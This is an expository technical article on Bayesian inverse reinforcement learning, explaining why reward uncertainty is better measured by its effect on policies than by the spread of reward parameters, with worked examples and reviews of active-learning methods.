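# Measuring reward uncertainty by its effect on policies instead of by the spread of reward parameters

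## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and why many rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, lists typical cases for IRL: an economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert drivers. Each has a log of decisions by competent people, but the log does not contain the reward.

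Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 1998, though control engineers had studied essentially the same problem since the 1960s. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite later uses in Google Maps and in vehicles driving through heavy traffic. These large applications generally learn one best-guess reward, which is a weakness because many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well and more data cannot always separate them. This weakness matters most when the learner can question the expert, because it must then decide what to ask next and when to stop. Both decisions depend on how it measures its uncertainty.

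### A decision process with two places

The usual model of the expert's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by γ. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

A delivery robot is either in a yard or at a dock. At each step it stays where it is or crosses to the other place, and crossing always succeeds. The reward is 1 for a step that begins at the dock and 0 for a step that begins in the yard, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A policy's value from a state is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects from there. Staying at the dock forever has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the yard, the best policy is to cross immediately and then stay at the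 dock, which has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

The optimal Q-value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. In the yard, crossing has a Q-value of 9 and staying has 8.1. At the dock, staying has 10 and crossing has 9.1. The better action's Q-value is 0.9 higher in both places, and this difference matters more for what follows than the values themselves.

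### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

Real experts slip, so a learner that took every observed action as optimal would soon run into contradictions. The common remedy is the Boltzmann expert, who picks better actions more often but not always:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

β is the expert's assumed reliability (some papers write c or η). At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert's choices approach optimal. An expert steering the robot crosses from the yard with probability 0.71 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 2. Most work in this area assumes the learner knows β, which is a strong assumption about people.

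Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), combined this model with Bayes' rule. Their learner starts with a prior, a distribution over rewards that expresses what it believes before seeing anything, and updates it on the demonstrations $D$:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{(s,a)\in D} P(a \mid s, R)$$

The result is the posterior. Suppose the learner starts with only two equally likely possibilities: the reward is 1 at the dock and 0 in the yard, or the reverse. With β = 1, seeing the expert cross once from yard to dock raises the probability of the first to 0.71. If the expert then stays at the dock for a step, the probability rises to 0.86, and a second step of staying raises it to 0.94. The prior can include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible reward, and a Beta prior,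 which favours extreme values, for tasks with a few valuable goals.

The apprentice policy is the policy a learner would use now, given its posterior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the optimal policy for the posterior's mean reward, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Using the mean is a sensible default, but it doesn't show how much the individual rewards differ.

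The posterior can be summed exactly over two candidate rewards, but not when the reward has a free number in every state. The standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that move through the space of rewards and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The rewards they visit are the reward samples. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, lays a grid over the space, proposes a random neighbour of the current reward, and compares their posterior probabilities. It moves if the neighbour is more probable, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by the current reward's. Because the algorithm uses only this ratio, it never has to compute the constant that makes the posterior sum to one. Most of the computation goes into the likelihood, which contains $Q^*$ and so depends on the best behaviour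 under the proposed reward. Each proposal therefore creates a new decision problem. To reduce the computation, PolicyWalk keeps the current optimal policy, checks whether it is still optimal for the neighbour, and updates it with a few rounds of improvement if it is not.

Even so, the method scales badly. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of reward parameters when rewards are small, and exponentially in the less favourable case. Computing $Q^*$ from a reward requires solving a planning problem, but computing the reward from $Q^*$ takes only one subtraction in the equation above. Bajgar and colleagues therefore infer a distribution over Q-values and derive the rewards from it. They also replace MCMC with a faster approximation. Together,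 these changes let them train on raw pixels, which had not been done before in Bayesian IRL.

### Three changes that leave the best policy alone

How much of the reward a posterior can identify from unlimited demonstrations depends on which changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged. Three such changes are standard.

The simplest way to change a reward without changing how it ranks policies is to add a constant to every reward. In a task that runs forever, this raises every policy's value by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies every policy's value by that number.

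The third, potential shaping, comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where the potential Φ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory, after discounting, each step's $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi(s')$. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other additive change may alter the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. Adding a constant $c$ is consistent with this result because it equals shaping with the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

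Two equivalent rewards can look very different, as in the robot example. If the dock has a potential of 10 and the yard a potential of 0, the robot no longer receives a steady reward of 1 at the dock. Instead, it receives a reward of 9 for arriving and a net penalty of 9 for leaving. The table compares this reward with the others, with β = 1 throughout.

| Reward | Yard: stay, cross | Dock: stay, cross | Lead of the better action | Chance that the expert crosses from the yard |
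|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Add 5 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Potential shaping | 0, 9 | 0, −9 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Double | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| Pay 0.5 in the yard | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

All five rewards have the same optimal policy, which is to get to the dock and stay there. But a Boltzmann expert behaves identically only under the first three. The expert's choice probabilities depend on the differences between Q-values within a state, a point that *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) makes for a closely related expert. Constants and shaping shift all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. Doubling the reward doubles the differences, so the expert makes fewer mistakes. A learner that knows β can therefore recover the scale of the reward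 from the error rate. A learner that does not know β cannot recover the scale, because doubling the reward and halving β predicts the same choices.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that this list is essentially complete. For a given β, the Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other kind of change. Where the reward depends on the next state, reward can be moved between the possible next states as long as the average for each state and action stays the same. The result also holds for the "soft-optimal" expert in Kang's note, who allows for future randomness when judging what an action is worth.

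A reward on the robot's state–action pairs has four numbers. Behaviour reveals only two quantities, the lead in the yard and the lead at the dock, and the two potentials account for the rest. Changing the potentials moves the reward along unidentified directions, which are changes that leave the probability of every possible observation the same. Along these directions, the posterior depends only on the prior, so part of its spread never shrinks, however long the expert goes on demonstrating. Doubling the reward, or giving a reward of 0.5 in the yard, is a change along an irrelevant direction. Data can reveal such a change, but the best policy stays the same.

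In tasks that end, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, which rules out the nonzero constant potential that would make this change harmless. If the robot's task ended on arrival at the dock, adding 5 to the reward for every step before the end would let the robot get more reward by loitering in the yard.

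### Asking questions

In active learning, the learner chooses which demonstrations to request instead of taking whatever it is given, as it has so far. Lopes and colleagues brought the idea to IRL. Their algorithm computes a posterior from an initial demonstration, scores every state, asks the expert for an action in the highest-scoring one, adds the answer to the data and repeats. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose a starting state from which the expert demonstrates a whole trajectory instead of a single action. They argue that a driver would rather drive for a while in a simulator than label hundreds of unrelated snapshots.

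The score is the acquisition function. A stopping rule determines when to stop asking questions. Often the rule is just a limit on the number of questions, but *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes a stricter one, in which a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed keeps requesting demonstrations until it can be confident that its policy is within an agreed margin of the best one.

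Many acquisition functions are based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_i$ it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with equal probability. The entropy of its type is 1 bit. If one toss lands tails, which has probability 1/4, the coin must be fair and the entropy falls to 0. If it lands heads, which has probability 3/4, the coin is twice as likely to be two-headed as fair, and the entropy falls to 0.92 bits. The expected entropy after the toss is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the toss has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.31 bits. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the idea of choosing experiments by EIG to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley. An outcome can be unpredictable without being informative. For example, tossing a coin already known to be fair has an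 outcome entropy of 1 bit but gives no information about the coin.

Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) stress in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that one can define an EIG for almost any quantity of interest, not only for a model's parameters. The coin example shows why the choice of quantity matters. Suppose the coin was minted in 1990 or 1991 with equal chance, and the learner cannot check the date. The entropy of type and year together starts at 2 bits, and no number of tosses will bring it below 1, so a learner that keeps tossing until it reaches zero will never stop. Now suppose the learner only needs to bet on the next toss at even stakes. Heads is at least as good a bet as tails whichever type the coin is, so the learner needs no test tosses.

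We can measure a reward learner's uncertainty about four things. The first is the reward itself. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues offer an acquisition function, Reward-EIG, for cases where the goal is to know the reward. The second is the actions that the reward implies. Lopes and colleagues pointed out that a learner can be very unsure of the reward and still have no doubt about what to do in a given state. The third, used by Brown and Niekum, is how much value the learned policy could lose compared with the best one. The fourth is which class of equivalent rewards contains the true one, after deciding which rewards count as equivalent for the purpose at hand, in the sense that Skalse and colleagues made precise.

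## First view: measure uncertainty about the reward itself

The most direct measure of a reward learner's uncertainty is how widely its posterior spreads over the reward parameters. The learner keeps querying the expert while reward samples from the posterior disagree, and stops once they nearly agree. Lopes and colleagues explained that this measure can mislead in a state with only one available action. The correct action there is certain even if the reward is completely unknown, so observing the expert provides no information.

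### Two actions with unknown rewards

Suppose an expert chooses again and again between two actions in a single state. The actions pay $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the learner's prior for each is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Both actions lead back to the same state, so their Q-values differ only by $r_1 - r_2$. A Boltzmann expert with known β picks action 1 with probability

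$$P(a=1 \mid r_1, r_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (r_1-r_2)}}$$

Write $d = r_1 - r_2$ for the difference and $s = r_1 + r_2$ for the sum. The formula contains $d$ but not $s$. Under the prior, $d$ and $s$ each have variance 2, and they are independent because $r_1$ and $r_2$ have equal variances. After any set of choices $D$, the posterior is therefore

$$p(d, s \mid D) \;\propto\; p(D \mid d)\,p(d)\,p(s)$$

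The data touch only the part with $d$ in it, so $s$ keeps its prior distribution for ever. Since $r_1 = (s+d)/2$, its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1 \mid D) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathrm{Var}(d \mid D)}{4} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d \mid D)}{4}$$

and the same holds for $r_2$. The variance of each reward starts at 1 and falls towards 0.5. The total of the two starts at 2 and falls towards 1, and it never goes lower.

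The table gives approximate figures for β = 1 and a true difference of 1. With these values, each choice adds about 0.2 to the precision (one divided by the variance) of $d$.

| Choices seen | Variance of $d$ | Variance of $s$ | Total variance of $r_1$ and $r_2$ | Joint entropy of $r_1$ and $r_2$, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.09 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 2 | 1.025 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051 | 2 | 1.003 | −0.22 |
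| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 2 | 1.000 | −1.88 |

After 100 choices, the learner estimates $d$ at about 1, give or take 0.22, and is almost certain that action 1 is better. Yet half of the original variance remains. A learner told to continue until the total variance drops below 0.9 would never stop.

Variance is also a poor acquisition function. Suppose we add a second state with a single action, whose reward has a prior variance of 1, and the learner always asks about the state with the most uncertain reward. One answer in the two-action state brings both variances there below 1. After that, the learner asks only about the one-action state, where the expert has no choice to make.

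### Conditional on what the data reveal, the prior stays put

The same thing happens in any model with an unidentified direction. Call the part of the parameters that fixes the probability of every observation φ, and the rest ψ. In the example, φ is $d$ and ψ is $s$. Because the likelihood is the same for every ψ, it cancels from Bayes' rule once φ is fixed:

$$p(\psi \mid \varphi, D) = p(\psi \mid \varphi)$$

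In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) state this as a general property of Bayesian models: conditional on the identified parameter, the unidentified part has the same prior and posterior.

Gustafson notes in *Concluding Thoughts* that the overall distribution of ψ can still change if the prior ties it to φ. Suppose the prior variance of $r_2$ is 4 instead of 1. Now $d$ and $s$ are correlated, since a large $r_2$ makes the sum high and the difference low. Both start with a variance of 5, and learning $d$ exactly reduces the variance of $s$ to 3.2. The expert's choices still depend only on $d$, so what the learner infers about $s$ comes through its prior and is no more reliable than that prior.

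A learner can always compute a posterior from a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to one). But Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warned that there is "no Bayesian free lunch" because for some quantities the prior and posterior are identical. With unequal variances, one such quantity is $s + 0.6d$. It is independent of $d$, and its variance is 3.2 before and after any amount of data.

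Setting $r_2$ to zero and learning only $r_1$ would remove the permanent variance, but it can make the computation worse. Florens and Simoni argue, based on latent-variable models, that MCMC explores the posterior better when the redundant parameter is kept in the model.

### Information gain ignores unidentified directions

The argument so far counts against measures of how much spread remains. Expected information gain (EIG) measures how much uncertainty the next answer should remove, and the difference turns out to be decisive. The pair $(d, s)$ contains exactly the same information as $(r_1, r_2)$, so the information that an answer $a$ carries about the reward splits into two terms:

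$$I(r_1, r_2;\, a) = I(d;\, a) + I(s;\, a \mid d) = I(d;\, a)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is the same as the EIG when one of its arguments is the answer to a question. The second term is zero because $s$ has no effect on the answer once $d$ is known. Information gain about the whole reward therefore equals information gain about $d$. This holds even if $s$ and $d$ are dependent under the prior, because the second term already conditions on $d$. In the state with one action, the answer is certain in advance, so the EIG is zero. A learner that maximises EIG will not ask about that state while any other question has positive EIG.

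The last column of the table shows that the joint entropy of the two rewards can also fall without limit while the learner finds out nothing about $s$. The usual measure of uncertainty for continuous quantities is differential entropy, which replaces the sum in the entropy formula with an integral and can be negative. Here, the joint entropy equals the entropy of $d$ plus the entropy of $s$, minus 1 bit for the change of coordinates. The entropy of $s$ stays at 2.55 bits, while the entropy of $d$ drops by 1 bit every time the standard deviation of $d$ halves and has no lower bound.

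A low joint entropy therefore doesn't prove that the learner knows the reward. The entropy also depends on the units, so stating both rewards in cents instead of euros adds 13.3 bits. Lopes and colleagues were wary of differential entropy for reasons like this, and preferred to divide the range of values into intervals and use ordinary entropy. Information gain doesn't have this problem because it is a difference between entropies, so the units cancel.

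Using entropy does not keep a learner from wasting questions if it chooses them by current entropy instead of by the expected reduction in entropy. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on a 6 × 6 grid with a valuable goal, three kinds of obstacle with unknown penalties, and a "jail" cell that the agent could not leave. One baseline always requested a demonstration from the state whose Q-values had the highest posterior entropy. It did better than picking states at random at first, but later did worse because it kept returning to states whose uncertainty no demonstration could reduce.

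The objection therefore holds against variance criteria, variance-based stopping and any other rule that treats remaining spread as a reason to ask another question, but not against queries based on information gain.

### Where information gain does waste questions

Information gain has a different weakness, which is that it counts information about irrelevant directions. After 100 choices, the learner in the example knows that $d$ is positive but not whether it is 0.9 or 1.1. The expert's error rate depends on the size of $d$, so the next answer still carries about 0.007 bits about that size, even though action 1 is best for any positive $d$.

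This would be harmless if the learner had nothing else to ask. But suppose it faces two decisions, with β = 1 in both. In the first, action 1 is better by either 0.5 or 3, with equal probability. In the second, the difference is 0.5, but the learner does not know which action is better. Asking about the first decision gives an EIG of 0.13 bits, because the expert errs 38% of the time if the difference is 0.5 and only 5% of the time if it is 3. Asking about the second gives 0.044 bits. A learner that maximises information about the reward therefore asks about the first decision, where it already knows what to do, and is left with an even chance of choosing wrongly in the second and losing 0.5.

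Bajgar and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on PAC apprenticeship learning that a learner that seeks the reward may keep refining its estimate in states that the apprentice already knows to avoid. The problem should be worst where the expert often errs in choices that the learner has already settled. When the gap between two actions is large and the expert almost never errs, each choice gives little information about the exact gap. At β = 1, a choice adds about one-thirtieth as much precision when the gap is 5 as when it is 1.

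### Critiques of a robot's behaviour

The existing methods differ mainly in what a person has to do and in how they estimate the gain. In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, by Cui and Niekum, the robot proposes a trajectory and the user cuts it into good and bad segments. The user doesn't need to know how to operate the robot, and a few cuts can label many actions. On the paper's 8 × 8 grids, a trajectory of eight actions needed two cuts on average.

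The method treats the label for each action as noisy evidence about the reward. It sets the probability of a "good" label to the probability that a Boltzmann expert would pick the action, and the probability of a "bad" label to one minus that. Both depend only on differences between Q-values within a state, so unidentified directions would not affect an exact calculation of the gain. If two actions are equally good, the formula gives each at most an even chance of a "good" label, although the user should call both good.

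To score a state–action pair, the algorithm draws reward samples from three posteriors: the current one, $p$; the one that would follow a "good" label, $p_+$; and the one that would follow a "bad" label, $p_-$. It then computes

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(p_+ \,\|\, p) + P(\text{bad})\,D(p_- \,\|\, p)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions. The probabilities prevent the algorithm from asking a question just because one answer would be astonishing. If the learner is 99% sure that an action is good, a "bad" label would shift the posterior a long way, but it will probably never come.

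Cui and Niekum take their candidate trajectories from the optimal policies of sampled rewards, because choosing the highest-scoring action at each step could make the robot shuttle back and forth, which a person would find hard to judge. They add up the gains along each trajectory, assuming that every earlier action received its expected label, and discount later gains by a factor of 0.9 per step because those gains depend on more assumptions.

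The estimate of $D$ is the weak point because it uses distances between neighbouring reward samples. The exact divergence ignores unidentified directions, but they still affect these distances, since the samples scatter along $s$ as well as along $d$. With many reward parameters, this scatter could make the divergence hard to detect. Bajgar and colleagues had a related problem when they used neighbour distances to measure posterior entropy on a 10 × 10 grid with 100 free rewards. The estimate became unreliable, and they replaced it with the entropy of a fitted normal distribution. The method also needs a lot of computation, because each candidate state–action pair requires two new MCMC runs.

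Cui and Niekum anticipated the objection about equivalent rewards. They answered that the set of possible rewards does not grow as evidence comes in, so its entropy should fall. This conclusion is sound, but the reason is incomplete, because a set that does not grow may stay the same size. Entropy falls on average because the labels depend on identified directions.

They illustrate the method on a 5 × 5 grid with five kinds of cell. Over four queries, the entropy of the posterior went from 231.6 to 159.9, 151.7 and 150.4, while the policy loss went from 32% to 28%, 24% and 0%. The largest fall in entropy came with a small improvement in the policy, and the policy loss reached zero when the entropy had almost stopped falling. This is a single run, but it fits the distinction between learning the reward and learning what to do.

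### Asking a designer to choose between rewards

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, put their questions to the person who writes the reward function. They start from inverse reward design, a method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. It treats the reward $w$ that a designer writes down as evidence about the true reward $r^*$, on the assumption that the designer has checked how the agent behaves in a training environment:

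$$P(w \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid w\,]\big)$$

Here ξ is the trajectory of an agent that optimises $w$ in training, so designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there.

A finished reward function shows little beyond which behaviour the designer considers best in training. In Mindermann and colleagues' example, Alice adjusts a flight-booking agent until it picks the $7 nonstop flight that she wants. She would also pay $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but this never comes up in training, and the agent later books one. Their algorithm instead asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that picks a $6 overnight flight and one that picks an $8 daytime flight, neither of which is her favourite. When she chooses the second, the algorithm can infer that she would pay more than $2 to avoid flying overnight.

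The example shows that whether a direction can be identified depends on the questions the learner can ask. Alice's final design doesn't reveal her dislike of overnight flights, but a comparison between two second-best options does. Changing the environment can also reveal more about the reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that a learner that can choose any transition probabilities can recover the reward as far as is theoretically possible, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically.

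The algorithm chooses the set of options $\mathcal{Q}$ that maximises the EIG about the true reward:

$$H[w \mid \mathcal{Q}, D] - \mathbb{E}_{r^* \mid D}\, H[w \mid \mathcal{Q}, r^*]$$

The first term is the entropy of Alice's answer. The second term subtracts the entropy that would remain if her true reward were known, which comes from noise in her answers. Without the second term, the algorithm would tend to choose questions that Alice finds hard to answer, even though her answers would reveal little about her reward.

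Searching through every possible set of options takes a lot of computation, since a pool of 100 rewards contains about 75 million sets of five. The algorithm instead starts with one reward and keeps adding whichever raises the score most, which takes a few hundred evaluations. Because many rewards lead to the same behaviour, a small pool can still cover most behaviours. Mindermann and colleagues also designed feature queries, in which Alice sets the weights of a few features, such as price, while the algorithm fixes the others.

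The experiments tested both kinds of question on flight booking and on navigation around hot and cold objects, using 20 queries per test and measuring regret in environments the learner had not seen. Large sets of options gave the learner more information at first. But small sets, even randomly chosen ones, led to better behaviour than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five queries, because they forced comparisons between second-best options. Active selection clearly outperformed random selection, especially in later rounds when little uncertainty remained. Building a set by adding options one at a time worked as well as picking the best of 10,000 random sets. Feature queries worked best when the algorithm chose both which weights to free and where to fix the rest.

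These results are encouraging for information gain about the reward, because the learner performed well in new environments as well as becoming confident. However, the designer was a simulation that drew its answers from the same formula the learner assumed, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people.

A learner can become confident in the wrong reward. In another experiment, Mindermann and colleagues gave the simulated designer a true reward with interactions between features, but had one learner assume that rewards are weighted sums of features. That learner's entropy became low while its regret in new environments stayed high, because its posterior had narrowed around a wrong answer when the true reward was not among its candidates. A learner that measured its uncertainty about actions or value from the same posterior would make the same error. When the learner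 allowed for interactions, it could infer them even though every question used only weighted sums.

### Computing information gain from the expert's answers

Reward-EIG, from Bajgar and colleagues, returns to ordinary demonstrations. It scores each starting state $s_0$ by the information that the expert's trajectory τ from there should carry about the reward:

$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \mid r, s_0}\big[\log p(\tau \mid r, s_0) - \log p(\tau \mid s_0, D)\big]$$

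The formula compares a trajectory's probability under one reward with its average probability over the posterior. A starting state is informative if different rewards make different trajectories likely from it.

The basic estimator in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* takes these steps for each possible start:

1. Draw a number of reward samples from the posterior.
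2. For each sample, simulate a few trajectories by a Boltzmann expert with that reward.
3. Compute each trajectory's probability under the reward that generated it, by multiplying the probabilities of its actions.
4. Compute its average probability over all the reward samples.
5. Take the log of the ratio between the two, and average this over all the trajectories.

The transition probabilities cancel from the ratio. The learner also does not have to compute a new posterior for each answer the expert might give, because it can reuse the same reward samples.

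The two-action example shows how this handles unidentified directions, since the calculation doesn't use the distance between rewards. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally likely samples, with $(r_1, r_2)$ equal to (2, 1) and (5, 4). They are far apart, but both predict that the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.73, so every log ratio is zero and so is the score. If the samples are instead (2, 1) and (1, 2), they are much closer together, but they predict probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the score for a single choice is 0.16 bits.

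The estimate cannot exceed the log of the number of reward samples, because each trajectory's own reward is part of the average. Bajgar and colleagues used 20 samples, so their limit is 4.3 bits. This limit should matter only if a single demonstration is very informative.

Simulating equally many trajectories from every start wastes computation on starts that are plainly uninformative. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also tried Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a running estimate of each start's score and of the error in that estimate. The next simulated trajectory begins where the estimate plus three standard errors is highest. Bayesian optimisation reached the same posterior entropy with about half as many simulated trajectories. With equal numbers of trajectories, it raised the computing time from 6.2 to 6.6 seconds per question. Drawing the reward samples took another 20 seconds with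 either method, so sampling from the posterior took longer than computing the acquisition function.

### Removing the unidentified directions explicitly

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between identified and unidentified directions into its algorithm. The learner chooses the environment in which a soft-optimal expert gives a demonstration. It keeps one best estimate of the reward parameters and a confidence region around it, instead of a full posterior.

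For each environment, they compute how sharply the optimal value curves as the reward parameters change. High curvature along a direction means that a few demonstrations will pin it down. Zero curvature means that no number of trajectories from that environment will. In the two-action example, where the expert picks action 1 with probability $p$, the matrix of curvatures is

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

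Raising both rewards together corresponds to the vector (1, 1), which this matrix multiplies to zero. That is the direction of $s$.

A Bayesian learner's prior determines its beliefs about $s$, but a learner that computes only a single best estimate has no prior to do this. When the environment is random, chance variation in the demonstrations can shift the estimate along directions that the demonstrations can't identify. Villin and colleagues prevent this by projecting the data onto the identifiable directions, which makes no difference in a deterministic environment.

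To choose the next environment, the learner compares the information each one would add with the information it already has. In the version Villin and colleagues used in their experiments, a direction in which the ratio of new to existing information is $x$ contributes $\log(1+x)$ to the score. An unidentified direction has $x = 0$ and contributes nothing. This method closely resembles D-optimal design, a classical method that chooses experiments to shrink the volume of the confidence region.

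Villin and colleagues also prove that, after enough initial data, the information still to be gained from an environment limits how much value the learned policy can lose there. This answers the complaint about irrelevant directions only under their definition of value, which includes a bonus for randomness. With that bonus, the ideal policy is itself soft-optimal, so its action probabilities depend on the exact size of $d$. The size of $d$ remains irrelevant for an apprentice that simply takes the better action.

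### When the reward is the goal

The best reason for measuring uncertainty about the reward is that sometimes the researcher wants to know the reward itself. Bajgar and colleagues mention studies that use IRL to understand what motivates mice in a maze or what drivers prefer. These studies don't need an apprentice policy. If a mouse prefers one corner to another, a reward difference of 0.5 and a difference of 3 are different findings, even though the best action is the same. A biologist's main result can therefore lie along a direction that is irrelevant to an apprentice. The size of a preference also matters when the reward must work in a new environment, where it may decide the best action.

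But the limit in the two-action example applies even to a biologist. With unlimited observations of the mouse's choices and a known β, the biologist can learn how much more the mouse values one option than the other, but not how much it values either one on its own.

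## Second view: measure uncertainty about the actions that the reward implies

A learner that only has to act well can ignore uncertainty about the reward that doesn't affect its actions. The second view therefore uses the induced policy distribution, which is made up of the policies that the reward samples imply, one for each sample. If these policies agree in some state, the learner doesn't need to ask about that state.

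Measuring uncertainty about the policy removes unidentified directions, since adding a constant or a potential-based shaping term to a reward leaves its policy unchanged. It also removes irrelevant directions if "policy" means the best action in each state, but not if it means the action probabilities of a Boltzmann expert, because those probabilities depend on how much better the best action is than the others.

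### From reward samples to a question

Lopes and colleagues choose each question in six steps:

1. Draw $N$ reward samples from the posterior.
2. Compute the policy $\pi_i$ for each sample, which gives a probability for every action in every state.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal intervals.
4. For each state $s$ and action $a$, find the fraction $\mu_{s,a}(k)$ of samples whose probability for that action falls in interval $k$.
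5. Compute the entropy of these fractions and average it over the actions.
6. Ask the expert what to do in the state with the highest average.

The score of a state is therefore

$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k}\mu_{s,a}(k)\,\log_2 \mu_{s,a}(k)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Call it the bin entropy. Suppose a robot at a junction can go left, straight on or right, and the learner has five reward samples and five intervals of width 0.2.

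| Reward sample | Left | Straight on | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Samples per interval, from lowest to highest | 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 2, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Entropy, in bits | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |

The average is 1.01 bits. Going right is a poor choice in every sample, so that action adds no uncertainty. The samples differ on whether going left or straight on is better, so the learner should ask about that.

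On a grid with 100 states, Lopes and colleagues needed about 12,000 reward samples, and each sample required solving a planning problem. They therefore also tried a shortcut that takes about 50 gradient steps to reach the most probable reward and then draws 20 samples around it, which requires solving only about 70 planning problems. The shortcut is risky if the posterior has several peaks, because the samples then all come from one peak and may imply the same actions even though the learner has not ruled out rewards near the other peaks.

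### Bisection, and a grid where choosing made no difference

The clearest example has 21 states in a row, numbered from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The expert can move left or right, and the reward is a parabola with its peak at 0.15. The learner knows that the reward is quadratic but not where it peaks or how steep it is. The first demonstrations cover only the three states at each end, so the learner can infer only that the peak lies between −0.8 and 0.8.

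In the run that Lopes and colleagues report, the learner asked about 0, then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. This is roughly bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval. The learner asks in this order because the sampled peaks lie on both sides of a state near the middle, so some samples favour moving left there and others favour moving right, while near the ends all the samples agree. Correct answers to the four questions place the peak between 0.1 and 0.2, which is as precise as this row of states allows. The learner used no questions to estimate the steepness of the parabola, which affects how often the expert errs but not which direction is better.

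On a 15 × 15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, a learner that chose its questions needed about a third as many samples as one that asked about random states, averaged over 50 trials. But on a 10 × 10 grid with a separate unknown reward in every state, choosing the questions gave no apparent advantage.

Lopes and colleagues attribute the difference to how much one answer reveals about other states. If only the goal's position is unknown, an answer in one corner rules out goals all over the grid. But if the prior treats each state's reward as independent, the rewards can produce any policy, so the learner has to visit nearly every state. They concluded that in that case no criterion could do much better than random choice.

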